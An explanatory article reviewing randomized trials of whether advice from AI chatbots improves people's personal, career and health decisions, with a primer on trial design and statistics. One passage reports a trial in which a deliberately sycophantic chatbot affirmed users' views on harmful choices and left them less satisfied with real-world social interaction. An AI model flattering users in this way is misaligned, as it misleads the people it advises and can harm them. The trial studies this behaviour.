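# What randomized trials show about whether AI advice improves people's decisions

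## How can a trial show that AI advice improved a decision?

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language. Millions of people ask them for advice on health, money, study, legal trouble and distress. In an early 2026 poll of US adults by the health policy organization KFF (2026), 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year, and 16% had used it to help decide whether to see a doctor. In a second poll that May (KFF, 2026), 29% used AI for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

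KFF found that 92% of those who had asked AI about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, though only 19% were very satisfied. Their satisfaction doesn't show whether the advice helped them. To find that out, researchers need to measure what people decided or what happened to them, and make a fair comparison with people who did not have the AI. The usual way to get a fair comparison is a randomized trial, which assigns people to groups by chance.

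### Why users and non-users make a poor comparison

Comparing people who already use AI with people who do not would cost less than a trial, but the result could mislead because the two groups already differ in other ways. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 20,847 people, found that 34% of daily AI users had household incomes of $100,000 or more, against 18% of everyone else. Daily users were also younger, more often male and about twice as likely to hold a graduate degree. Wealth and education tend to go with better health, so AI users might look healthier for reasons unrelated to AI. Other differences could make them look less healthy. About one in five of those who used AI for health told KFF that a major reason was the cost of seeing a provider, and people who cannot afford a doctor may well start out sicker.

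Statistical adjustment accounts only for differences that researchers measured. After adjusting for age, gender, education, income and other traits, Perlis and colleagues still found higher odds of at least moderate depression among daily AI users. They point out that AI use might cause depressive symptoms, depressive symptoms might lead people to use AI more, or neither might cause the other. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which explanation is right.

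The size of the error is usually unknown, but a trial from outside AI measured it. For *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019) enrolled 4,834 employees of the University of Illinois and randomly assigned 3,300 to a group that could join a wellness program of health screening, a lifestyle questionnaire and activities. The other 1,534 could not join. Among the employees who could join, those who took part had medical costs $137 a month lower than those who did not, and adjusting for background differences narrowed the gap only to $104. When the economists used the random assignment instead, they estimated that taking part increased medical spending by $18 a month, an effect well within the range of chance. The first comparison was misleading because participants had already been spending $1,384 a year less on medical care than non-participants before the program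 began.

Random assignment works because nobody chooses which group a person joins. Suppose 1,000 people join a study and a computer tosses a coin to assign each one to a group. Income, anxiety and willingness to use a chatbot will be spread roughly evenly between the groups, and so will traits that no one thought to record. A later difference between the groups then comes from either the treatment or chance, and statistics can estimate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the standard guide to reporting such trials, therefore ranks well-designed and properly run randomized trials as the most reliable evidence on the benefits of healthcare.

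Random assignment's protection can weaken once the trial is under way. People drop out, perhaps more from one group than the other, and members of the group without AI can use a chatbot on their phones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes another problem, specific to AI evaluation, in which a company updates the model partway through the study.

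### Four levels of measurement

Even a fair trial has to compare its groups on something that matters. In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman feels a tightness in her chest one evening that spreads to her left arm. She describes it to a chatbot, which answers that these can be signs of a heart attack and that she should call an ambulance.

She finds the answer clear and calm, and gives it five stars. This is a **rating**, which covers anything people say about the advice, such as whether they were satisfied with it, trusted it or found it helpful. Ratings are easy to collect, but they don't show whether the advice improved her decision. She might have given five stars just as readily to an answer that wrongly blamed indigestion and told her to rest.

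The next measure is **uptake**, whether she acts on the advice. If she calls the ambulance, the chatbot has influenced her. Uptake matters because ignored advice cannot help, but it doesn't show whether the influence was good. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, found that 75% of people reported following a chatbot's personal advice, but they had no lasting gain in well-being over a group that had chatted with one about hobbies.

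**Decision quality** is whether a patient made the right choice by a standard set before the trial. For example, a panel of doctors reads a description of her symptoms and agrees that she should call an ambulance. If she does, her decision counts as correct, even if her pain turns out to be a strained muscle.

The **final outcome** is whether she recovers afterwards. In other fields it might be an exam result, a change in income or the verdict in a case.

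The outcome of a decision is often a poor guide to its quality. Imagine 100 people with her symptoms, of whom 10 are having a heart attack. If all 100 stay at home, they have all decided wrongly, but 90 of them come to no harm. A trial that measured only health outcomes would therefore need a great many people to detect an improvement in decisions. A trial that measured decision quality would detect it much sooner, but its result would be only as good as the panel's standard, and a panel focused on missed heart attacks may give too little weight to the 90 unneeded ambulances.

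People's beliefs about their health can also diverge from their actual health. *Illinois Workplace Wellness*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's results page for the wellness trial, summarizes a later paper on the same employees. Those offered the program became slightly more optimistic about their own weight, cholesterol, blood pressure and blood sugar, but clinicians' measurements of their health showed no significant effect after two years. A trial that measured only beliefs would have reported a success. *Principles and Guidelines* uses the phrase "a credible answer to the wrong question" for a sound causal estimate on a badly chosen measure.

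### Reading the numbers

Suppose a trial gives 100 people a chatbot and another 100 no help, and asks everyone what they would do about the same case of chest pain. Sixty people in the chatbot group choose correctly, compared with 50 in the other group. The simplest **effect size** is the difference between the percentages who chose correctly, which here is 10 percentage points.

Medical papers often give an **odds ratio** instead. The odds of a correct choice are 60 to 40, or 1.5, in the chatbot group and 50 to 50, or 1, in the other group. Dividing 1.5 by 1 gives an odds ratio of 1.5, where 1 would mean no difference. The chatbot group is only 1.2 times as likely to be right, however, because its probability of a correct choice is 60% rather than 50%. The odds ratio is close to this ratio of probabilities when an event is rare, but the two can differ substantially when it is common.

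For scores on a scale, researchers usually divide the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. If anxiety scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the chatbot group ends 4 points lower on average, the effect size is 0.4. If the scores follow the usual bell-shaped curve, about two thirds of the chatbot group would be less anxious than the average person in the other group. How much an effect of that size matters depends on the subject and on what the treatment costs. For yes-or-no outcomes, Hopewell and colleagues ask for both relative and absolute effects. Readers need both because a treatment that cuts deaths from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 halves the risk (the relative effect) but prevents one death per 1,000 people (the absolute effect).

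Any such figure would have been somewhat different with other people in the trial. An **uncertainty interval** gives the range of effects compatible with the data. For the 10-point difference above, the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +24 points, so the chatbot might do slight harm or a lot of good. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between +6 and +14 points. Most trials report a confidence interval, which comes from a method that captures the true effect in 95% of repeated trials. Others report a Bayesian credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the effect, given the data and the model's assumptions.

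Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment did nothing, is below 0.05. In the small trial, the p-value is about 0.16. The best estimate is still a 10-point gain, although many readers would take the result to mean that the chatbot made no difference. Because the trial is small, its **statistical power**, the chance of getting a significant result if a true 10-point effect exists, is only about 30%. Raising it to the customary 80% would take nearly 400 people in each group.

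The mistake has a long history in medicine. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. They declared the treatments equally effective, even though the confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant effect, but the pooled results showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

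In AI trials too, a result that is not statistically significant does not show that the advice had no effect. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in Kenya, reports an adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure of 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The result is not significant, because the interval runs from a 45% cut in the odds to an 8% rise. Only about 2 in 100 patients had a treatment failure, so even a 45% cut would spare fewer than 1 patient in 100. Any benefit is therefore probably modest.

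A null result can be informative when its confidence interval is narrow. Jones and colleagues compared their intervals for medical spending and absence from work with 112 earlier estimates of wellness programs' effects, and could rule out 94 of them.

Another safeguard is **preregistration**, in which researchers publicly record what they will measure and how they will analyze it before they collect any data. A team that tests 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless chatbot at the usual significance threshold of 0.05 has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result by luck. If the team publishes only that result, readers cannot tell that it tested the other outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends naming a single primary outcome beforehand and, for new claims about AI, using a stricter threshold of 0.005.

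The second is **intention-to-treat analysis**, which compares people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used what they were given. In another invented trial, 60 of the 100 people in the chatbot group open the chatbot, and 42 of them choose correctly. Of the 40 who ignore it, 12 choose correctly. The group makes 54 correct choices in total, the same number as the comparison group, so offering the chatbot did not improve decisions. Users did better than non-users, at 70% against 30%, because the people inclined to open the chatbot were more likely to choose well anyway. Dropping the non-users from the analysis would bring back the bias that random assignment removed. An intention-to-treat result therefore measures the effect of offering the AI, which can be much smaller than its effect on those who use it.

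### What the comparison group gets

The same chatbot can look impressive or pointless depending on what researchers compare it with. In the invented figures below, everyone starts with an anxiety score of 50, and the chatbot group scores 41 a month later.

| The comparison group gets | Score after a month | Question the trial answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | Is the chatbot better than no help? |
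| A place on a waiting list | 47 | Is it better to have the chatbot now than later? |
| Usual resources, such as web search or a family doctor | 44 | Does the chatbot improve on what people already do? |
| An active comparison, such as a self-help workbook | 42 | Is the chatbot better than another real form of help? |

Even the people who get nothing improve by four points, because people tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many recover in time without it. A before-and-after study would count those four points as part of the chatbot's effect. Comparing the chatbot with a waiting list controls for the passage of time, but people who expect help soon may put off looking for it elsewhere, which would make the chatbot look more effective than it is.

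For someone deciding whether to recommend a chatbot, the most practical comparison is with people using their usual resources. But those resources are changing. KFF notes that many search engines now display AI-written summaries, so a group told to search the web may be reading AI advice too.

An active comparison is the most demanding of the four, and the most useful for working out which part of a treatment produced the effect. A person who spends 20 minutes with a chatbot gets advice, but also attention, a break from other things and the sense of having done something about the problem. Luettgau and colleagues had their comparison group talk to a chatbot too, but about hobbies, so that the groups would differ mainly in topic and advice. If the groups end up level, however, both treatments may have worked equally well or neither may have worked, and researchers need a third group that gets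 neither treatment to find out which.

### Which studies count as evidence

A study provides direct evidence on whether AI advice improves decisions when it assigns people at random and measures more than how they rate the advice. Polls can still show who asks AI for advice and why. Surveys like that of Perlis and colleagues can point to possible harms early, and Altman and Bland warn that a lack of firm proof may not justify inaction on public health. Ratings are useful when the same trial also measures decisions or outcomes, because comparing them shows how well people can judge the advice for themselves.

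Benchmarks score an LLM's answers to fixed questions, with no human user involved. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that in a randomized trial of health advice, models that did well on benchmarks performed worse when real people consulted them. A high benchmark score shows that a model can give good advice, but it doesn't show that people obtain that advice, understand it and act on it.

*Principles and Guidelines* offers a template sentence for stating what a trial found, and a claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond the evidence. For the small chest-pain trial, the sentence would be roughly: among adults judging a described case of chest pain in a single session, access to this chatbot changed the share of correct choices by an estimated 10 percentage points compared with no help (95% confidence interval −4 to 24); claims about other symptoms, people or models would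 need further evidence.

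## Do people follow personal advice from AI, and does it leave them better off?

Trials of advice on personal problems mostly measure whether people followed the advice and how they felt afterwards, rather than whether they made good decisions. This is because no panel can judge whether someone should leave a dull job or forgive a friend with the same authority as doctors judging whether someone with chest pain should call an ambulance.

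The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran the main trial of this kind in July 2025. Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, and had each talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used consumer models. Two to three weeks later, they asked participants whether they had followed the advice and measured their well-being again. About 95% came back, at similar rates in every group, so dropouts are unlikely to have distorted the results.

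### How the trial worked

Participants first chose one area, either health, careers or relationships, and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping or felt that their career had stalled. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups. In eight of the groups, a total of 2,046 people discussed a problem from their chosen area with GPT-4o. These groups covered every combination of three features, each switched on or off.

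One feature was a long set of safety instructions telling the model to give only evidence-based advice, check for reasons the advice might not suit the person, and refer people to an expert when necessary. When this was off, the model had a short instruction to keep the user safe instead. Another feature was a request for actionable advice, meaning specific steps such as avoiding coffee for a few hours before bed. The last was access to personal information, including demographic details and questionnaire scores. Each feature was on for about half of the 2,046 people, so the researchers could estimate its effect using data from all of them.

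The ninth group, of 256 people, talked with the same model about a hobby or interest. This was the comparison group.

A smaller model checked each of GPT-4o's replies before anyone saw it. The researchers had trained this model on about 6,300 examples of advice that clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors had rated for harm. When it flagged a reply, GPT-4o wrote another. The researchers reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged 0.09% of all GPT-4o's replies to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply. That rate is low, but it depends on expert ratings that showed only slight to fair agreement, even after the researchers discarded the least consistent raters. Ordinary ChatGPT users didn't have this filter, so the trial cannot show that unfiltered advice is safe.

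### How many people followed the advice

In the eight advice groups, 75.6% of people reported at follow-up that they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, a difference of 16 percentage points (95% credible interval 10 to 22). Personal information raised the share who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other two features had no clear effect.

GPT-4o gave advice in the hobby group too, making about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. It might recommend a new game to someone who collects games, for instance. The group's 59.5% therefore measures how often people took up suggestions about their hobbies, not what they would have done without advice. Many of those suggestions were presumably easy and pleasant to follow.

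The 75.6% is best read as the share of participants who said they had acted on the conversation in some way. Nobody checked what they did, and some may have misremembered or said yes because they thought the researchers hoped to hear it. Because the answer was yes or no, someone who went to bed earlier once also counted the same as someone who changed their whole routine.

Luettgau and colleagues were most concerned about high-stakes advice. They had an AI system grade the main suggestion in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. More than 60% of people reported following even the highest-stakes suggestions, and the share who followed advice did not clearly fall as the stakes rose. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice. The researchers concluded that users do not rely on AI less when more is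 at stake.

That conclusion is plausible, but this part of the trial was not randomized. People with serious problems may have been more determined to act on them. Some high-stakes advice is also worth following, such as a suggestion to see a doctor about a worrying symptom. To show that people trusted the AI too much, a trial would have to vary the quality of the advice and find that people followed bad advice about as often as good advice.

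### What happened to people's well-being

Participants answered 90 questions from standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, social life, work and mood. The researchers combined the answers into one well-being score using factor analysis, a method that looks for what the answers have in common and gives more weight to the questions that reflect it most strongly. One unit of the score is roughly one standard deviation. Using a single score prevents anyone from picking the most favorable of ten questionnaires afterwards. But the common element accounted for only 27% of the variation in the answers, so a change confined to one part of life, such as better relations with a manager, would barely move the score.

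The table gives the differences in how much people's scores had changed since before the conversation, with 95% credible intervals.

| Comparison | Just after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice against hobbies | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Advice with personal information against hobbies | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
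| Followers against non-followers, advice groups | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followers against non-followers, hobby group | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby, partly because talking about a hobby gave people a temporary lift. By the follow-up, the difference had almost disappeared. The interval around it is narrow, so any average advantage of personal advice over a chat about hobbies was probably smaller than 0.04 standard deviations, which is tiny. The two groups also gave similar answers when the researchers asked them directly whether the advice they followed had made them feel better.

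People whose advisor had personal information about them were slightly better off at follow-up (by 0.05 standard deviations) than people whose advisor did not, but only as well off as the hobby group.

An average can hide serious harm to a few people, so the researchers also looked for individuals who had got worse. They used two short screening tests, one for depression and one for anxiety, on which a score of 3 or more out of 6 suggests a possible disorder. They counted people whose score had risen from below 3 to 3 or above, and people whose score had risen by at least 2 points. Roughly 6% to 8% of each group had deteriorated by these measures, and there was no sign of a difference between groups. This is reassuring only about large harms. In a hobby group of 256 people, 6% to 8% is 15 to 20 individuals, so the trial could easily have missed a rise from 7% to 10%. It also tested one conversation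 in the general population, whereas the most alarming reports about chatbots concern vulnerable people who used them for long periods.

### Why the followers' gains are not evidence that the advice worked

People who followed the advice had gained 0.11 standard deviations more by the follow-up than people who did not. The trial gives two reasons to doubt that this difference means AI advice works for those who take it.

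The gap was at least as large in the hobby group, at 0.17. If acting on advice about a personal problem had a special benefit, the gap would probably be larger in the advice groups.

Following the advice also cannot explain why people who later did so had already improved more than others by the end of the 20-minute conversation, before they had a chance to act on it. Some people may have arrived ready to make changes, and this readiness may have both lifted their mood and led them to act. Others may have tended to give positive answers, reporting both that they had followed the advice and that they felt well.

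Participants were randomly assigned a topic to talk about, but they chose whether to follow the advice. Comparing those who followed it with those who didn't has the same flaw as comparing employees who joined the Illinois wellness program with those who stayed out. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids that flaw, but it is a weak test of the effect of following advice because uptake in the two groups differed by only 16 points.

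### What the hobby comparison leaves open

In the trial, people who had one conversation with GPT-4o about a personal problem had no higher general well-being two to three weeks later than people who had one about a hobby. This finding is narrower than the claim in the paper's title, that advice from AI does not improve people's well-being. It is also narrower than the claim in Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, which cited the trial as a reason to think that following AI advice is unlikely to improve one's life.

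Every group had a conversation, so the trial cannot show whether both conversations helped or neither did. Well-being had returned to roughly its starting level in both groups by the follow-up, which makes a large shared benefit less likely, but it might have fallen over those weeks if people had talked to no one.

A general well-being score may also be the wrong way to judge advice about a particular problem. Suppose a man asks how to talk to his manager about his workload, follows the advice and gets one project taken off his list. The advice worked, but his answers to questions about his friendships, aches and general outlook may not change. Good advice can also make people feel worse for a while, as when it persuades someone to end a relationship or get a lump examined. Two to three weeks is also too short for most people to find a new job. A better trial would ask people at the start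 to describe their problem and what would count as progress, then check for that progress later.

### Trials of longer use

Many people use AI every day, so a single session is a small dose. In the same institute's next trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 UK adults to chat with an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They randomly assigned people to discuss emotional and personal topics or to debate UK policy. By the end, the personal-topics group scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than the policy group on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being (95% confidence interval −0.11 to −0.01). Yet they had come to rely on the AI more than the policy group had, and the gap in reliance widened over the month.

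In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had one conversation, and its topic made no difference to their emotional health a month later, which agrees with Luettgau and colleagues' follow-up result. Kirk and colleagues also compared the two trials and found that people's emotional health was about the same after a month of personal conversations as after a single conversation, but better after a month of policy debate. They suggest that personal conversations may take the place of something more useful rather than doing direct harm. This explanation is tentative because they did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

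A US trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a group that used no AI. The researchers assigned 1,364 people either to that group or to 12 conversations over three weeks with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, the neutral version presented several perspectives, and the challenging version argued back. The researchers chose topics on which affirmation might be harmful, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

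People found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on its advice. Its users were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. Emotional well-being did not differ between the three versions. The main results compare the versions with one another, so they don't show whether any version was better than no AI.

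People seem to become more willing to take an AI's advice as they use it more. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people discuss their relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. With each session, people said they were readier to take its advice, whether or not it had information about them. Unlike in the UK trial, personalization at first made people less ready to take the advice, by about 0.4 standard deviations. This was probably because of how the researchers told the model to use personal information, since one of the two personalized versions relied on memories of earlier sessions and still scored lower on the first day, when it had no memories. Personal information may therefore make advice more persuasive or more off-putting, depending on how the model brings it up.

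Longer use may also change whom people turn to next. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a 28-day study conducted with OpenAI, found that daily ChatGPT conversations shifted people's preferences for discussing personal issues from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. Whether this shift harms people depends on how AI advice compares with the help they would otherwise have got from friends, family or professionals, and none of these longer trials measured that.

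### Career advice compared with pen and paper

Trials of career advice come closer to measuring whether people made progress on a particular problem. They also show how much results depend on the comparison group. *Putting AI into career coaching* (Ebner, Hofer and colleagues, 2026) compared people who used a chatbot that followed a coaching script with people on a waiting list, in a trial of 82 people. Negative feelings fell more in the chatbot group over three weeks, but any structured attention to people's careers might have had the same effect.

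In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) tested that possibility by randomly assigning 517 employed adults to set career goals with an AI coach based on Claude Sonnet, with a written questionnaire on similar topics, or with no support. Two weeks later, people rated their progress on a 7-point scale, averaging 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. The coach was significantly better than no support, with an effect size of 0.33, but the effect size for the coach over the questionnaire was only 0.08.

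The questionnaire group's result suggests that much of the benefit came from taking time to think about one's goals. People who used the coach were much more satisfied just afterward than people who filled out the questionnaire, so satisfaction ratings exaggerated the coach's advantage. The analysis covered only 323 of the 517 people. With about 110 in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage for the coach to an advantage of about a third of a standard deviation.

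In another trial, reflecting with an AI worked slightly less well than writing alone. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team led by Serena Soh had people reflect on their careers for four days, either with a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly identical questions in an online journal. In the larger of its two studies, with 277 recruits, people who had used the agent ended up slightly less committed to their career plans, more doubtful about them and with a weaker sense of purpose, by 0.08 standardized units or less. A month later they were exploring a wider range of careers, which might serve some of them well, and someone with a poor plan should perhaps become less committed to it.

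Nepal and colleagues then looked for an explanation in the transcripts. The journal prompted people for each decision once, but the agent asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended the study with the most doubt. Pressure may create doubt, or people who were already doubtful may have hesitated more, which led the agent to press them.

An AI can also do too much of the work for people. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, had 470 people reflect on their past year. Half then wrote three personal goals themselves, and the others received three goals that an LLM had written from their reflections. The LLM's goals met the usual criteria, such as being specific and measurable, far better. But two weeks later, 46.6% of the people who received them had acted on at least two, compared with 72.8% of those who wrote their own.

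The two trials measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that people readily follow AI advice. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, someone who tried one suggestion from a 20-minute conversation could truthfully report following the advice. Chi and colleagues measured action on several goals and compared it with what people did about goals of their own. By that stricter test, people acted less on the AI's advice than on their own plans.

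## Do members of the public make better health decisions with AI?

Doctors can supply a standard for judging people's health decisions, unlike their personal ones, but researchers seldom use one. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, covers 96 articles on chatbots as a source of health information for the public. In most of them, researchers judged the chatbots' answers or asked users for their impressions, and few observed what people did with the information.

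*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Oxford trial in which 1,298 UK adults read a scenario describing symptoms and decided what they would do. The researchers measured the quality of these decisions by comparing them with doctors' decisions.

### The Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues used ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. In one, they told participants that they were a 20-year-old student who had developed a very severe headache while at the cinema with friends. Each scenario also described the person's daily life and medical history, including irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which ones mattered.

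Participants chose which of five levels of care they needed, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. The three doctors who wrote the scenarios had all agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions, and a participant's answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one of them.

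The researchers randomly assigned 340 people to use GPT-4o, 343 to use Meta's Llama 3 and 314 to use Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The remaining 301 could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service's. Each person completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

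AI made no clear difference to the level of care people chose. About 43% of all responses were correct, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and none of the three AI groups differed from the comparison group by more than chance could easily explain. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on each difference is roughly 6 percentage points, so AI might have helped or harmed slightly. In every group, people tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors recommended.

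AI users were worse than the comparison group at naming relevant conditions. They named at least one in less than 34.5% of responses, whichever model they used. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the comparison group as in the AI groups combined (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If AI users named one in a third of their responses, the comparison group would have done so in about 47%. The comparison group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that doctors would want to rule out. Most people gave two responses, which the statistical tests treated as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably a little larger than the interval shows, but the gap is too wide for this to explain it.

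Bean and colleagues conclude on their project's website that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". Their trial supports this for naming conditions but not for choosing care, where the groups did equally well. Choosing care matters more for a person's health, since someone who goes to hospital with the wrong diagnosis in mind will still see a doctor.

### Where the right answers got lost

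When the researchers gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked the same two questions, the models almost always named a relevant condition, so their medical knowledge was not the main problem.

| Share of responses that were correct | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
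| User names one afterward | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in about 95 of every 100 scenarios given to it directly. When people described the scenarios to it, it named one in about 66, so about 29 correct answers never appeared in the conversation. People named a relevant condition in fewer than 35 of every 100 final responses, so they left out at least 31 more correct answers that GPT-4o had given them.

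To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model was likely to suggest.

The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. One model focused on a user's mention of Saudi Arabia, which had little to do with the problem. Another gave a British user part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number. In two conversations, a model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave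 more detail.

Users also struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final responses, and 38.7% of these were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

The scoring for naming conditions may exaggerate the gap between people and the models working alone. One relevant condition was enough for a correct response, so longer lists had more chances to be right, and people listed few conditions. The level-of-care question avoided this problem by allowing only one answer, and GPT-4o alone still beat its users on it by about 20 points, though Llama 3's lead over its users was small enough to be due to chance. Even someone who gave GPT-4o every detail and followed its recommendation would have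 chosen the wrong level of care about a third of the time.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test medical models on questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from one such benchmark, MedQA. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but these scores had little relation to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions related to a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users' responses to that scenario were correct.

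Some developers use another LLM to play the patient, which is cheaper than recruiting people and still involves a conversation. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, considerably better than the human participants did.

Besides inflating the average, the simulation only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard when choosing a level of care, and it did not predict which they would find hard when naming conditions. The simulated patients also behaved much more uniformly than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either in all ten conversations or in none. Adam Mahdi, who co-authored the trial, argued in the University of Oxford's announcement (2026) that AI systems need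 testing with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials.

### How far the Oxford result applies

The participants in the trial weren't ill and worked from written scenarios. Real patients can feel their symptoms, can answer questions that a scenario doesn't cover and have a stronger reason to keep asking. They may also be frightened or in pain, and they don't have a doctor's written account of their symptoms to consult. It is hard to say whether these differences would make AI more or less useful. Bean and colleagues used scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they recommend moving to more realistic tests once AI succeeds in simple ones. Their scenarios covered common conditions, and AI might have a greater advantage with rare diseases that people would struggle to find through a search engine.

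The comparison group could search the web, so the trial cannot show whether AI is better than no help. For people without a good public health website in their language, the choice may be closer to AI or no help. The trial also required people in the AI groups to use a chatbot, and people who choose to use one may be better at it.

The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and far more capable models have appeared since. They describe their results as a lower bound on performance, but doubt that higher benchmark scores will necessarily help real users. A newer model might give users better questions and clearer explanations, or it might only have more medical knowledge, and gaps in that knowledge did not cause most of the losses.

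Newer products can still make serious mistakes without a user involved. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, partly to help people judge how soon to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that, on 60 written cases, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Researchers would need to repeat the Oxford trial with newer models to find out whether those models help people decide.

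### Chatbots that interview the user

If people leave out important symptoms, a chatbot could ask about them, as a doctor would. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested this with 13,917 people who had real symptoms. It recruited them through the Fitbit app and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of a symptom checker built on Gemini. In one version the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis, either with the standard questions that doctors learn in training or with questions the model chose.

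The researchers then checked whether the AI's five suggested diagnoses included the one participants said a healthcare provider had given them. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led version. Versions that asked standard questions were right 78% of the time, and versions that chose their own questions were right 72% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

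This suggests that interviewing people can recover some of the information they would otherwise leave out. Breda and colleagues scored the AI's diagnoses, not what people understood or did, so the study doesn't show that people made better decisions. In the Oxford trial, people often reached the wrong answer after a model had given them a right one, and a better interview would not necessarily prevent that. The accuracy figures come from 517 people who had seen a provider and reported a diagnosis, and these people may differ from those who stayed at home.

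In a small randomized study, participants rated an AI that asked for context as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, *Towards Better Health Conversations*, 2025). But *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, warns that such questions can make people feel better understood and so more willing to accept an answer that is still flawed.

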